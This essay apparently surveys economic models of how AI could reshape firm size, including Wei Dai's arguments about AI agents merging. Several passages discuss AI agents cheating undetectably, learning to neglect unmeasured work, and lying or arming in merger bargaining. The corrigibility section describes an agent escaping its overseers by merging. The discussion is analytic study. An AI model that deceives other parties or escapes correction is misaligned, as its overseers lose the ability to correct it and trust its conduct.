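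Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralisation may weaken people's reasons to acquire skills, though in their model this happens only in cases like the middle row. Above the threshold, the managers invest more under a central owner than they would if they were the owners.

### Knowledge that headquarters cannot take over

To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, and that he cannot pass this knowledge on. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has a deal with only one manager can then run only that manager's café. The multiplier no longer helps headquarters and that manager, and a unit of investment brings him *V*/3 + *v*/6. He would get α*v*/2 more if he owned the café. Headquarters has the same incentive to invest whoever owns the cafés, so the managers should own them however large λ is.

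In the example with λ = 1.5, central ownership yields 246 when the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, compared with 262 under local ownership. If AI can record that knowledge so that headquarters can own it, and the cafés are otherwise unchanged, central ownership yields 269 and becomes the better arrangement.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much more knowledge transferable. AI can read old records, learn a skilled worker's habits from transcripts, and find patterns that no person could have noticed. They see earlier versions of this in retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers rather than shop managers decided what each shop would stock.

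These cases show that information technology can move decisions to the centre. They are weaker evidence about how it affects the boundaries of firms, since Walmart already owned its shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. However, cheaper transport and imports could also have helped large chains.

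### How much headquarters can handle

Knowing everything is of little use to a headquarters that cannot think it all through. In a larger version of the model, the firm has *N* units and headquarters can process only *K* of them. Coordination multiplies the value of investments only in the units it processes. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With two units that headquarters can fully process, this is the old condition, 1 + 3α. With ten units and α = 0.2, the threshold depends heavily on headquarters' capacity:

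| Units headquarters can process | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is raising *K*. Language models can read hundreds of pages or more at once, and other software can find relevant records in very large collections. As *K* approaches *N*, a modest gain from coordination is enough to justify central ownership.

These figures are unreliable partly because the formula assumes a unit that headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing when its manager works with headquarters. A sensible headquarters would leave such a unit alone, and the unit would still add *v*. The threshold at *K* = 5 would then fall from 2.49 to about 1.49. The formula rules out this kind of selective intervention, so it may make central ownership look worse than it is.

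The other feature has the opposite effect. The formula treats a manager who joins after headquarters as if no other manager had joined yet. With ten managers, some others have usually joined already, and under local ownership they bring their own units. If headquarters could coordinate those units too, local ownership would offer most of the same benefit. The managers would then invest more under central ownership only if λ exceeded 1 + α*N*(*N* + 1)/2. This threshold is still 1 + 3α for two units, but it is 12 for ten, even if headquarters can process all of them. The result for two cafés is sound, but the larger formula is a poor guide to how far a firm with many units should centralise.

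### Managers who still want something for themselves

In the model, AI changes what headquarters can know, but each manager still invests for his own benefit and bargains over the result. If an AI agent that shared headquarters' goal ran each café, it would invest whatever amount was best for the whole firm, and there would be nothing to bargain over. Ownership would then make no difference in the model, because all three parties always end up running the cafés together. The prediction of larger firms therefore applies to a period in which AI informs headquarters while people still run the units. The model does not show whether a firm staffed by AI agents would have any limit on its size.

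In this model, as in Grossman and Hart's, bargaining costs nothing, so central ownership helps only by changing how much people invest beforehand. The proof does not use the usual reason for expecting AI to favour large firms, which is that a central computer can coordinate what scattered owners cannot.

AI might change α as well as *K*. A café manager who relies on headquarters for accounts, advertising and supplies could get much of this from an AI system instead. If that raised α from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold for two cafés would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that headquarters' knowledge may also become transferable, which could help local owners, but they still expect centralisation where the gains from coordination are large. They do not estimate λ or α for any real business.

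### Reasons to leave decisions where they are

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe several forces that work against centralisation. AI systems learn most easily from situations that occur often, so a person may still judge rare cases better, such as an unusual medical scan. Some decisions also depend on things a person notices by being there, like a customer's expression. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these human advantages to shrink as AI improves, so this is probably the least durable of the limits they describe.

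Distance is a harder limit. No signal travels faster than light, so better communication can shorten delays but not remove them. A rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth, and trading firms put their computers close to the exchange. But this limit affects where decisions are made more than who owns the machines that make them. A firm can own a thousand machines that each react on the spot, provided it trusts them to pursue its aims.

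Contracts between AI agents would also be incomplete. AI agents could foresee more situations than people do, but they would also create new situations for other agents to foresee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that distributed AI agents may therefore need residual control rights of their own. These rights matter only if the agents have different goals or different knowledge. Copies that share one goal may need the freedom to act locally, but they have no reason to protect that freedom from each other.

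The law may also forbid efficient arrangements. Privacy rules can prevent a firm from pooling data, and licensing rules require a human pilot or physician. Merger control can block an acquisition even when the combined firm would have lower costs. It is less of an obstacle to a firm that grows by running more copies of its AI agents, because that firm doesn't have to buy another. To limit that kind of growth, governments would need other powers, such as the power to break up a firm. People may also prefer a human judge or coach even where the law allows an AI.

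### Obstacles that come from people

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig change one or two features of a standard model. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, go further and ask whether the limits on firm size apply to AI at all. In their view, the obstacles that stop human firms from growing indefinitely seem specific to people. People can put only part of what they know into words, and only slowly, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, but a designer could in principle give an AI agent goals that leave it no reason to shirk, so nobody would need to monitor it.

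Laziness is only one of the limits economists have found on the size of firms. A manager may work very hard at lobbying for his own division, and an AI agent rewarded for one division's sales has the same reason to exaggerate its case. To prevent this lobbying, designers would have to make every agent pursue the whole firm's interests, which is a much stronger requirement than making it willing to work.

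Hadfield and Koh compare an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract, because a designer cannot say in advance what the system should do in every situation. The designer therefore cannot be sure what an AI agent is pursuing, and AI agents may find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. Hadfield and Koh also point out that people support informal promises with payments, as in the bonus model of Baker, Gibbons and Murphy. Designers usually train AI agents for narrow goals, so firms may need to give them something like money, or a record of past behaviour, for such promises to work.

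A 2025 model by the economist Zhong is relevant to the problem of orders losing their meaning as they pass down a hierarchy. Each decision-maker in a chain may correct an error or introduce a new one, and the chain works best when the one with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors goes last. Suppose an AI agent corrects 80 per cent of the errors it receives and introduces errors into 10 per cent of the correct decisions. If every layer were like that, the error rate would level off at about 11 per cent, however many layers there were. In the earlier example of orders passing through layers of managers, nobody corrected mistakes, so the loss grew with every layer.

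The calculation assumes that each layer makes its mistakes independently. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same AI agent may all make the same mistake. If two copies misread a report in the same way, the second will probably not catch the first one's error. A firm would then need different systems to check each other, and would lose some of the simplicity that made copies attractive.

Hadfield and Koh also expect new advantages of size. AI agents generate data as they work, and the firm can use the data to improve them. It can then copy the improvement to every AI agent it runs, whereas a human worker has to teach colleagues one by one. But this advantage belongs to whoever owns the AI system and the data. If an AI developer sells the same improved system to thousands of small firms, it may become very large while its customers stay small.

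### A sudden change from many firms to a few

Firms might grow suddenly even if the cost of running them falls gradually. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model that Koh developed with Chen and Elliott, in which firms can merge and combine their capabilities or split and divide them. Over time, it becomes cheaper for one firm to maintain unrelated capabilities, and similar capabilities become valuable in different markets. At some point the economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

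A much cruder example shows how a small fall in coordination costs can move an economy from specialised firms to a single giant firm. Suppose that any two capabilities in the same firm earn an extra 10 from being used together, and that coordinating the pair costs *c*. A firm with *s* capabilities has *s*(*s* − 1)/2 pairs and gains 10 − *c* on each. If *c* is 11, every merger loses money and all firms stay specialised. If *c* falls to 9, every merger is profitable. The gain grows with size, since adding one capability to a firm that has 50 brings in 50, while joining two single capabilities brings in 1.

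The jump depends on *c* being the same for every pair. If each extra capability made all the others harder to coordinate, firms would stop growing at some intermediate size, and that size would rise smoothly as costs fell. Whether the change is sudden therefore depends on Coase's question of how fast the cost of organising rises with size, and the answer is assumed in the example. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms need not have power over prices, and that consumers need not lose even if firms have that power.

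### Cheaper markets and smaller firms

Some papers from 2026 look at the other side of Coase's balance, the cost of using the market. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that AI agents will make it so cheap to combine services from many suppliers that small specialists will replace large firms in some industries. They disclose that they founded Mantix, a company that builds software for this kind of business.

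Klein and Wieczorek base their argument on the number of connections between services. If every service has to connect to every other, 10 services need 45 connections and 100 need 4,950. If they all follow a shared standard, such as the Model Context Protocol for linking AI systems to outside tools, each needs only one connection, so 100 services need 100. They predict that adding a supplier will then cost about the same however many there already are. Their evidence so far is only anecdotal, and they leave proper tests to later work.

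Someone still has to check the results. If a task involves *k* suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek put the cost of checking it at *bk*^γ + *dqk*², where *b* and *d* are constants and *q* measures how often the suppliers' results have to agree with one another. The exponent γ is below 1 if the same tests can serve many suppliers. If *b* = *d* = 1 and γ = 0.5, checking a task with 16 suppliers costs 4 when the suppliers are independent (*q* = 0) and 29.6 when *q* = 0.1. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect small specialists to do well at work such as research or drafting, where people can easily review or reverse the results, and badly at work on safety systems or a bank's core accounts.

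This formula does not include ownership. One firm that owned all 100 services could use the same standard internally and save the same 4,850 connections. Cheaper connections make it easier to divide work into small pieces, but they do not determine whether the pieces have one owner or a hundred.

Klein and Wieczorek argue for separate owners where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Suppose that keeping up with one area of law costs 100 a year. A specialist with 200 clients can cover that by charging each of them 0.5, so buying is cheaper for a firm than doing the work itself unless the purchase costs more than 99.5 to arrange. Where knowledge is stable, as in logistics or routine manufacturing, they expect AI to favour larger firms, because it lets managers supervise more people and reduces the distortion of orders described in Williamson's 1967 model.

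This explains why a law firm buys its research from a specialist, but the specialist could belong to a much larger company that serves the same 200 clients. Klein and Wieczorek reply that a large firm has to coordinate its updates and is slow to replace a failing internal team. These are Williamson's bureaucratic costs, and Klein and Wieczorek assume that AI will not remove them. They also expect a few very large companies to run the standards that connect everyone, while mid-sized firms are squeezed out. The average firm could therefore be smaller even with a handful of giants. At one point they call this outcome "economically inevitable", although their argument depends on checking being easy and knowledge changing fast.

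Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, agree that AI agents make it cheaper to assemble services on the market, but they think responsibility will keep some work together. A general AI agent can replace much of an AI product built for one profession, such as accounting or law, by finding and linking the tools itself. It cannot easily replace the accountant who signs an audit or the records needed to defend the audit in court. In *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), they conclude that a firm can give a task to an outside supplier when the result is easy to check and responsibility for it can be transferred. Otherwise, they say, the firm should keep control of the evidence and the approval, even if outsiders do parts of the work.

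A law firm might therefore buy document searches from anyone but produce the final advice itself. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where firms employ people directly if their work is hard to measure. It also implies that better AI would not be enough to break up such firms, because courts and customers would have to accept results that no identifiable person is responsible for.

Hydari and Muzaffar also expect hold-up to return in a new form. The company that runs the general AI agent decides which suppliers the agent uses. A small supplier that adapts its product to one such agent has made a specific investment, like the printer who installed a press for a single publisher. The company can then send customers to another supplier or copy the product. An open standard lets the supplier connect to other AI agents, but it does not bring the supplier those agents' customers. Suppliers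 who foresee this may sell themselves to the company or avoid depending on it, so firms may still merge even when AI makes the market cheaper to use.

In *Structural Dissolution*, a draft working paper, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that AI will make the boundary between firm and market obsolete, a much stronger claim than the other papers make.

### Which cost falls faster

The two camps disagree less than their predictions suggest. In Coase's terms, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model lowers *c*, the cost of organising a transaction inside the firm, by letting headquarters know and process more. It assumes throughout that bargaining between separate owners costs nothing. Klein and Wieczorek emphasise a fall in *m*, the cost of leaving a transaction to the market, though they recognise that AI also makes large firms easier to manage.

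Suppose each transaction costs 10 on the market, and a firm with *s* transactions pays 2 + 0.08*s* to organise one more. The firm grows until the two costs are equal, at 100 transactions.

| What AI changes | Cost on the market | Cost inside the firm | Size of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 + 0.08*s* | 100 |
| Halves the cost inside | 10 | 1 + 0.04*s* | 225 |
| Halves the cost on the market | 5 | 2 + 0.08*s* | About 38 |
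| Halves both | 5 | 1 + 0.04*s* | 100 |
| Stops the cost inside from rising with size | 10 | 2 | No limit |

Coase's rule compares the cost of organizing a transaction inside a firm with the cost of making it through the market. One technology can lower both costs, as on-board computers did in trucking. If AI halves both, firms stay the same size, even though every transaction has become cheaper. The rule can therefore predict whether firms will grow or shrink only if we already know which cost will fall by more.

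A large fall in *c* is not enough to produce a single giant firm. Halving the cost inside the firm made it a little over twice as large, and cutting that cost to a tenth would make it about twelve times as large, but its size would still be limited unless the cost also stopped rising with size.

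## Whether AI agents could merge without these limits

Some writers on AI think the cost of organising work inside a firm would stop rising with size if AI agents did all the work. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued this in two forum posts in 2019. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes AI agents with different goals turning themselves into one agent. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* describes a company replacing its workers with AI agents that all share the same goals from the start.

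### Dai's two arguments

The first argument relies on *utility functions*. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Dai suggests that two AI agents could combine their functions and act as a single agent. They would then not need laws to keep the peace between them. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that very capable robots would respect people's property because the robots would need the same laws to deal with one another. Dai thinks merging would remove that protection.

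In the second argument, which doesn't involve utility functions, every worker in a company is an AI agent that tries to do what the chief executive wants. No agent shirks or hides information from a colleague, so the company can stop paying people to check. Dai believes that almost all the costs of coordination inside firms come from differences in values. Without those differences, a company could keep growing as long as size brought any advantage.

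One such advantage comes from merging two monopolies. Suppose one firm is the only maker of an engine, which it produces at no cost, and another is the only maker of the boat that uses it. At a price of *P*, the boat maker sells 12 − *P* boats. The engine maker earns most by charging 6 per engine. The boat maker then charges 9 and sells 3 boats, so the engine maker earns 18 and the boat maker earns 9. A single owner would charge 6, sell 6 boats and earn 36, so customers would pay less and the owner would earn more than the two firms combined. Dai expects companies of AI agents to make gains like this in one industry after another. Considering only efficiency, he sees no reason why copies of one AI system should not run the whole economy.

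The philosopher Nick Bostrom had similarly observed in his book *Superintelligence* that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. Dai also recalled a paper by Carl Shulman on software copies of human brains. A firm made of such copies would have to choose between giving each task to the person best at it and having workers who all share the same values. Dai thinks copies of an AI system could specialise and still keep the same values.

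### Copies of one manager

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review code, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers, all with the same judgement, and a central version would absorb what each of them learned. Patel expects almost no miscommunication, because the copies could exchange the internal states of their neural networks instead of writing reports. He gives himself a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right.

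Patel does not conclude that one firm would take over everything. He borrows an argument from the essayist Gwern Branwen that a planner needs an outside measure of success, which for a company is its profit or loss. A company that grows too large may do well by its own measures while drifting away from what customers want. This resembles Rothbard's argument about internal prices, but it could apply to a firm long before it became the only producer of anything.

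He also expects shareholders to have more trouble than they do now, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know as little as before. Bostrom noted that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. The same loyalty would leave shareholders without anyone inside to warn them. If investors foresaw this, they might refuse to put in more money, and the company could then grow only as fast as its profits allowed. That last step goes beyond what Patel says, but it would mean that perfect loyalty inside the firm tightens a limit on its size.

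The forum post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* makes a less cautious claim than Patel does. It says that a company of AI agents never becomes inefficient, because it can always copy itself, and that the fastest-growing company will therefore absorb the rest. But the post also assumes that everybody can buy the same AI. If so, the fastest-growing company would run a chip factory no better than the factory's current owner does, and would gain from buying it only if the two businesses were worth more together. Luck and an early start could explain why some people end up owning most of the shares, but not why all the businesses should have one management.

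### Shah's reply

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's second argument "quite compelling" for AI agents that reliably do what one person wants, but he pointed out that different copies would still know different things and that moving information between them takes resources. In his experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from his employer.

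Dai answered with a comparison from Robin Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*. Hanson compared a dozen separate companies with one company that had a dozen divisions, whose managers kept the same accounts and incentives as before. The chief executive would look for rare chances to help and otherwise leave the divisions alone. This is selective intervention. Dai concluded that the cost of sharing a complicated plan cannot stop a firm from growing, because headquarters can leave a division to work on its own whenever sharing the plan would cost too much.

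Hanson suspected that such a company was possible but that few chief executives would choose to run one. An executive who leaves his divisions alone has little to do, and might deserve less pay than the managers under him. The experiments in Zurich, where people gave up money to keep control, fit this explanation. An AI headquarters with no desire for control and no salary to justify would not have this problem.

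Shah then argued that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms and would survive or fail together. Dai replied that headquarters could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money, though he admitted that it might be hard to judge how much that division helped the others. Shah had assumed that each division would become a monopoly in its field, but he was not sure of this. He guessed that the effect was small, and came to agree that conflicts of interest matter more than the other costs.

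They may have dropped this point too soon, because separate accounts are useful only if headquarters responds to them, and the integrated chemical producers that Mullainathan and Scharfstein studied largely ignored a market price they could have looked up. Dai also still had some doubts. Hanson had once written that people whose values match perfectly may still coordinate badly. Dai asked what else coordination required and got no answer.

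They disagreed more about politics. Shah expected competition law to keep preventing giant companies, and worried more about governments gaining power their citizens could not control. Dai thought that monopolies in different industries might merge legally, and that a country that put its whole economy under one AI system would outgrow the others. Shah doubted that countries compete in a way that eliminates the less efficient ones. Dai cited as evidence of such pressure that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, but conceded that the episode is also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

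A different objection to Dai is that the ability to coordinate grows gradually. Today's AI agents cannot merge, and when AI agents first take over important decisions, they may be only a little better at cooperating than people. Trade and law would still be useful to them then, and people would see power becoming more concentrated and could respond before it went too far. It is reasonable to expect the ability to grow gradually, but power might concentrate more suddenly. In the model by Koh, Chen and Elliott, the economy shifted abruptly to a few large firms even though costs fell gradually.

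### Whether copies stay one agent

Dai and Patel both assume that copies of an AI system share a goal. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, another forum post, goes further and treats them as a single mind. People need prices, contracts and property because they cannot see each other's thoughts or transfer skills directly. AI systems can split and recombine, and one can share what it has learned with another by copying numbers between their networks. According to the post, asking how such systems would trade is like asking how the two halves of a brain trade.

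Several readers objected that copies which keep learning at work will gradually become different systems, and the new skills of one may no longer work in the others. Copies can share text instead, but each can take in only a limited amount at once (its *context window*). Copies that work for different companies also see documents they must keep secret from one another. The post's author replied that a summary is usually enough, since people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years and an AI system would already have the general skills.

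That is a good answer about skill, but it mostly leaves open whose interests a copy serves. According to a comment on *The Artificial Self*, a post about how AI systems model themselves, groups of coding agents cooperate because someone gave them the same task. A shopper's AI agent that meets a shop's sales agents has no reason to show them its internal state, even if the same company built all of them from the same model.

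*How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of who should be liable for what AI agents do, asks whether an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself has become seventeen agents. It proposes counting coherent sets of beliefs and desires, and warns that behaviour can mislead because two copies may act alike while pursuing different goals. Training can also divide one model. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* gives the example of a model that receives one kind of training when it writes code and another when it criticises code. As long as the model can tell the two situations apart, it may be more accurate to think of it as two agents.

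Philosophers also disagree about what counts as an individual AI mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that David Chalmers rejects the idea that the model itself is the individual, partly because one model behaves so differently from one conversation to the next. He prefers to treat each *thread* as an individual, meaning a series of runs in which each continues the conversation from the one before. *AI identity is not tied to its model* found that agents on Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages, did not particularly identify with the model they ran on. One described a change of model as "waking up in a different body". Such remarks are weak evidence, because what a system writes about itself may not predict what it does.

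A firm needs to know what a copy will do when its own assignment conflicts with the interests of the whole, but it doesn't need to answer the question about minds. Suppose a copy runs a division that earns 10 a year, and closing the division would save the other divisions 15. A copy that shares the firm's goal will recommend the closure, while an otherwise identical copy whose goal is its division's profit will argue against it.

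### The limits one at a time

Dai and his critics discussed coordination costs in general. The table below instead takes the models of the firm separately and shows what would happen to each limit if AI agents replaced people. These answers are inferences from the models, so they are no more reliable than the models. "Reliable commitment" means that an agent can bind itself to a promise and the other side can see that it has.

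| Limit | Copies with one goal | Different goals, weak commitment | Different goals, reliable commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tasks | Gone | Remains | Remains |
| Lobbying | Gone | Remains | Smaller |
| Unenforced promises | Gone | Remains | Gone if both sides can see the quality |
| Informed owner | Gone | Remains | Gone |
| Ownership and investment | Gone | Remains | Gone if both sides can see the investments |
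| Layers of managers | Smaller | Remains | Remains |

The worker with a machine stopped all upkeep when he earned a small commission on output. An AI copy that shared the firm's goal would divide its time in the best way, with 36 hours of production and 9 of upkeep, without any commission. If the AI agent has a goal of its own, its ability to commit reliably does not help, because nobody can measure the upkeep. The firm could still give production to one AI agent and upkeep to another, without having to find enough work to keep a human mechanic busy.

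The problem can return during training. If the developers reward only the output they can measure, every copy may learn to neglect upkeep. The copies would then agree with one another but not with the owner, who would be no better off than an employer whose whole staff neglects the machines.

Two managers spent 50 between them lobbying for a new plant, and their reports gave headquarters facts worth 30. Copies with one goal would share those facts and spend nothing on persuasion because, as Dai points out, they can simply ask each other for honest information. If headquarters could reliably commit to ignoring all reports, the managers would believe it and stop lobbying. The firm would save the 50 but lose the 30, leaving it 20 better off than with lobbying and 30 worse off than with copies.

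Reliable commitment solves the problem of the unpaid bonus more completely. If the buyer who owned the machine could commit to paying the full bonus, the two would reach the best surplus, 12 per period. Because no court can judge the part's quality, he would also have to commit to being honest about it. The well-informed owner is an easier case because he only has to commit to replacing anyone who fails, whatever the files show.

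In the plant example, a supplier and a buyer who shared one goal would invest 2 and 1 and reach the best surplus of 2.5, whoever owned the plant. Parties with different goals could reach the same surplus if they could commit reliably. They could sign the contract with sealed reports and a fine, and Hart and Moore's objection to it would fail if they had made themselves unable to renegotiate.

Layers of managers are different, because orders can lose content even when everybody wants the same thing. Suppose a firm has 1,000 units that each produce 1,000 pages of information a day, and the AI system at headquarters can consider 5,000 pages at once. It can read everything from five units, or five pages from every unit. More copies at headquarters could read all of it, but somebody would still have to combine what they had read. Distance has a similar effect.

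Neither limit by itself stops a firm of like-minded copies from growing. A headquarters that cannot read a unit's pages, or cannot reach the unit in time, can leave the decision to the copy in that unit. The gain from adding another unit shrinks towards zero but does not become a loss. Williamson thought selective intervention was infeasible among people, but it is feasible among such copies, and Dai is right to that extent.

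If AI agents can't verify each other's goals, or if they share errors, the gain can become a loss. The last column of the table applies only if one AI agent can check another's promises. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a forum question from 2023, compares reading an AI system's source code to reading a person's brain scan. Dai answered that two AI agents could jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise. Each would still have to verify the successor, whose design the other might understand better. A reader of the post about the two halves of the brain added that an AI agent that has learned to cheat will also try to cheat other AI agents.

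Williamson's argument applies in a new form if copies of an AI system make the same errors. Suppose ten firms independently choose how to make a product, and each has an 80 per cent chance of choosing well. On average eight of them do, customers move to those eight, and the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If one company buys all ten and puts copies of the same system in charge, with the same information, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20 per cent. Headquarters cannot avoid this by leaving the divisions alone, since the copies would all make the same choice. The company could put a different AI system in each division, but those systems might have different goals, and then the other limits would apply again.

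### A merger with fixed weights

An example shows what two AI agents with different goals would gain by merging. Agent A wants forests planted and agent B wants rivers cleaned. Each controls 50 units of resources and spends 14 of them guarding against the other, leaving 36 for its own goal. A scores √*x* when *x* units go to forests, and B scores √*y* when *y* units go to rivers, so without a merger each scores 6.

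The merged agent needs no guards, so it has all 100 units to spend. It maximises *w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√*y*, where *w* is the weight on A's goal. The total is highest when one more unit would add the same amount in forests as in rivers, so √*x*/√*y* = *w*/(1 − *w*).

| Weight on A's goal | Units for forests | Units for rivers | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 36 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
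| 1/2 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 4/7 | 64 | 36 | 8 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 |

Both gain when the weight lies between 3/7 and 4/7. They have to bargain over the weight, and can't just agree on equal weights, because utility functions have no common unit. If A doubled every number in its function, it would make the same choices. But the plain sum of the two functions would become 2√*x* + √*y*, which has the same effect as a weight of 2/3, and B would refuse.

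Suppose they bargain by Grossman and Hart's rule, under which each receives the resources it could use without a merger plus half of what the merger saves. Each then gets 36 + 14 = 50. Before the talks, A can spend 4 units on weapons that would force B to spend another 12 on guards if the talks failed. A could then use only 32 units alone and B only 24. The merger would save 40 of the remaining 96 units, so A would receive 32 + 20 = 52 and B 24 + 20 = 44.

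| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | A 50, B 50 | A 44, B 52 |
| A arms | A 52, B 44 | A 46, B 46 |

Whatever B does, A ends up with 2 units more if it arms, and the same is true of B. Both therefore arm, and each receives 46 instead of 50, which is still more than the 36 it started with. A buys the weapons only because a threat helps it in the merger talks. If no merger were possible, A would not buy them, since they would only reduce its resources from 36 to 32. Ordinary firms waste resources in the same way when they haggle, but here the waste comes before the merger instead of after it.

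Lying can take fewer resources. If A convinces B that its guards cost only 6, A appears able to keep 44 units on its own, so the same rule gives it 54. If both exaggerate more and each claims it could keep 52 alone, the claims add up to 104. The merger then appears to gain them nothing, and they may reject it even though it would have raised their joint resources from 72 to 100.

In this example, A and B may each be serving their owners faithfully when they buy arms. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that aligning each AI system with its owners does not remove the danger of failed bargaining between systems. He thinks developers can prevent it better than the AI systems that come later. The example supports him on this point, because the two owners could agree on a weight before either agent had anything to threaten with.

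Agents that disagree about the future may also prefer a merger whose weights depend on what happens over one with fixed weights. Suppose A puts the chance that next year will be wet at 80 per cent and B puts it at 20 per cent. Both would prefer a merger that gives A a weight of 0.8 in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, because each then expects, by its own forecast, to score about 8.25 instead of 7.07. Once the year comes, one goal will receive about 94 units and the other about 6. Both agents can therefore agree to a merger that starts as an even compromise and ends up pursuing one side's goal almost entirely.

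### When every promise holds

In Crémer's reverse puzzle, two firms sign a contract to behave as if they had merged. Human firms cannot rely on such a contract, but AI agents could if they were able to commit to anything. A and B could each promise to dismiss the guards and spend 50 units on their own goals, which would give the same result as a merger at equal weights. The engine maker could promise to supply engines at cost for a fixed fee between 18 and 27. The boat maker would then charge 6 and sell 6 boats, and both would earn at least as much as before.

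The reverse also holds, because a merged agent could promise to run two divisions exactly as separate firms would, and it would keep that promise. One owner and separate agents bound by contracts could therefore achieve the same things. It seems to follow that perfect commitment makes the boundary between agents irrelevant and does not push them to merge.

This conclusion, which Dai never draws, weakens the link he makes between easy coordination and a single unified agent. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives an example that supports it. In a paper on civilisations in distant parts of the universe, he argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals to get the full gains from trade. They could do this even though they could never merge.

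In Coase's terms, perfect commitment removes much of the cost of both organising inside the firm and using the market. The remaining costs would decide how many agents there are, and some of them could be quite minor. Two agents that merge have to verify one successor thoroughly, but only once. Agents that sign contracts have to be sure that every partner remains bound, but they can end a contract more easily than they can undo a merger, and they keep the protection of making different mistakes. All else being equal, even a small sales tax of the kind Coase discussed could produce one giant firm, and a law against mergers could prevent it.

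A hundred AI agents bound to the same weighted sum would then deal with outsiders much as one agent would, so their number would matter less than it seems to. Dai's worry that AI agents would not need human laws among themselves applies to both cases.

### AI agents that people can correct

Perfect commitment also conflicts with corrigibility, which many AI developers want. A *corrigible* AI agent lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai argues that such an agent seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or not corrigible in the same way. He gives no detailed reasoning, but the argument probably runs as follows. If people can change the merged agent, the partner that was not corrigible has given them control over its goal. If they cannot, the corrigible partner has escaped its overseers by merging, which a corrigible agent should refuse to do.

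"Impossible" may be too strong here, as it was for selective intervention. Suppose A's overseers can rewrite the merged agent so that it spends everything on forests, which would leave B with a score of zero. At equal weights, B expects 7.07 if they leave the agent alone and can have 6 without merging, so it will merge as long as it thinks the chance of a rewrite is below about 15 per cent. A contract is less risky for B, because B keeps its own 50 units if the overseers change A and A stops cooperating. B's score then falls only to 6, provided it can put its guards back at once, so it would sign however likely a change was. On this reasoning, corrigible AI agents would tend to stay separate and trade, as firms do.

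Dai concludes that any method of keeping AI safe and competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AI systems. If contracts can achieve most of what a merger can, corrigible agents lose little by not merging. Otherwise, owners who want to compete will be tempted to give up the power to correct their agents.

Two corrigible agents could merge if their overseers agreed to correct the merged agent only jointly. General Motors and the Fisher brothers did something similar when they put the shares in a trust whose four trustees had to act unanimously. The overseers' agreement would keep either of them from rewriting the goal alone, but it would also let either one block a shutdown that the other thought urgent.

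## Measurements of AI agent teams and of firms that use AI

Copies of an AI system that share one goal should escape most of the limits on firm size, but they may still lose information as it passes between them. Researchers can measure part of this loss because they already run teams of AI agents on scored tasks. The members of a team are usually copies of one or a few models, and they all work for the same user on the same task, with no budgets of their own to defend. If such a team does worse than a single agent with the same resources, the loss probably comes from coordination itself rather than from conflicting interests.

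Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of AI agent teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure, involving how designers specified the task, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of results. Their public data now include 1,642 runs of seven systems, according to *ToMAS* (2026), a later benchmark built from the data. The runs show that AI agents can misunderstand each other even when they want the same thing. They do not show that a single agent would have done better, since it might have failed at the same tasks.

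A follow-up by Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 failed runs. The main problem was often that the team failed to recover from a mistake or settled on a bad answer together, and seldom a mistake in the first round. Many failures began when the AI agents first saw one another's answers, and some teams talked a member out of a correct answer.

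### Extra attempts and teamwork

A team of five AI agents also gets five chances to find the answer. Suppose one agent solves a problem 60 per cent of the time. If five copies work separately, at least one of them succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. A team of five that succeeds 90 per cent of the time does much better than one agent but worse than five separate attempts, as long as someone can tell which answer is right. *PACE* (2026), a proposed method for testing agent teams, warns that comparing a team with a single attempt mixes up the gain from working together with the gain from extra attempts.

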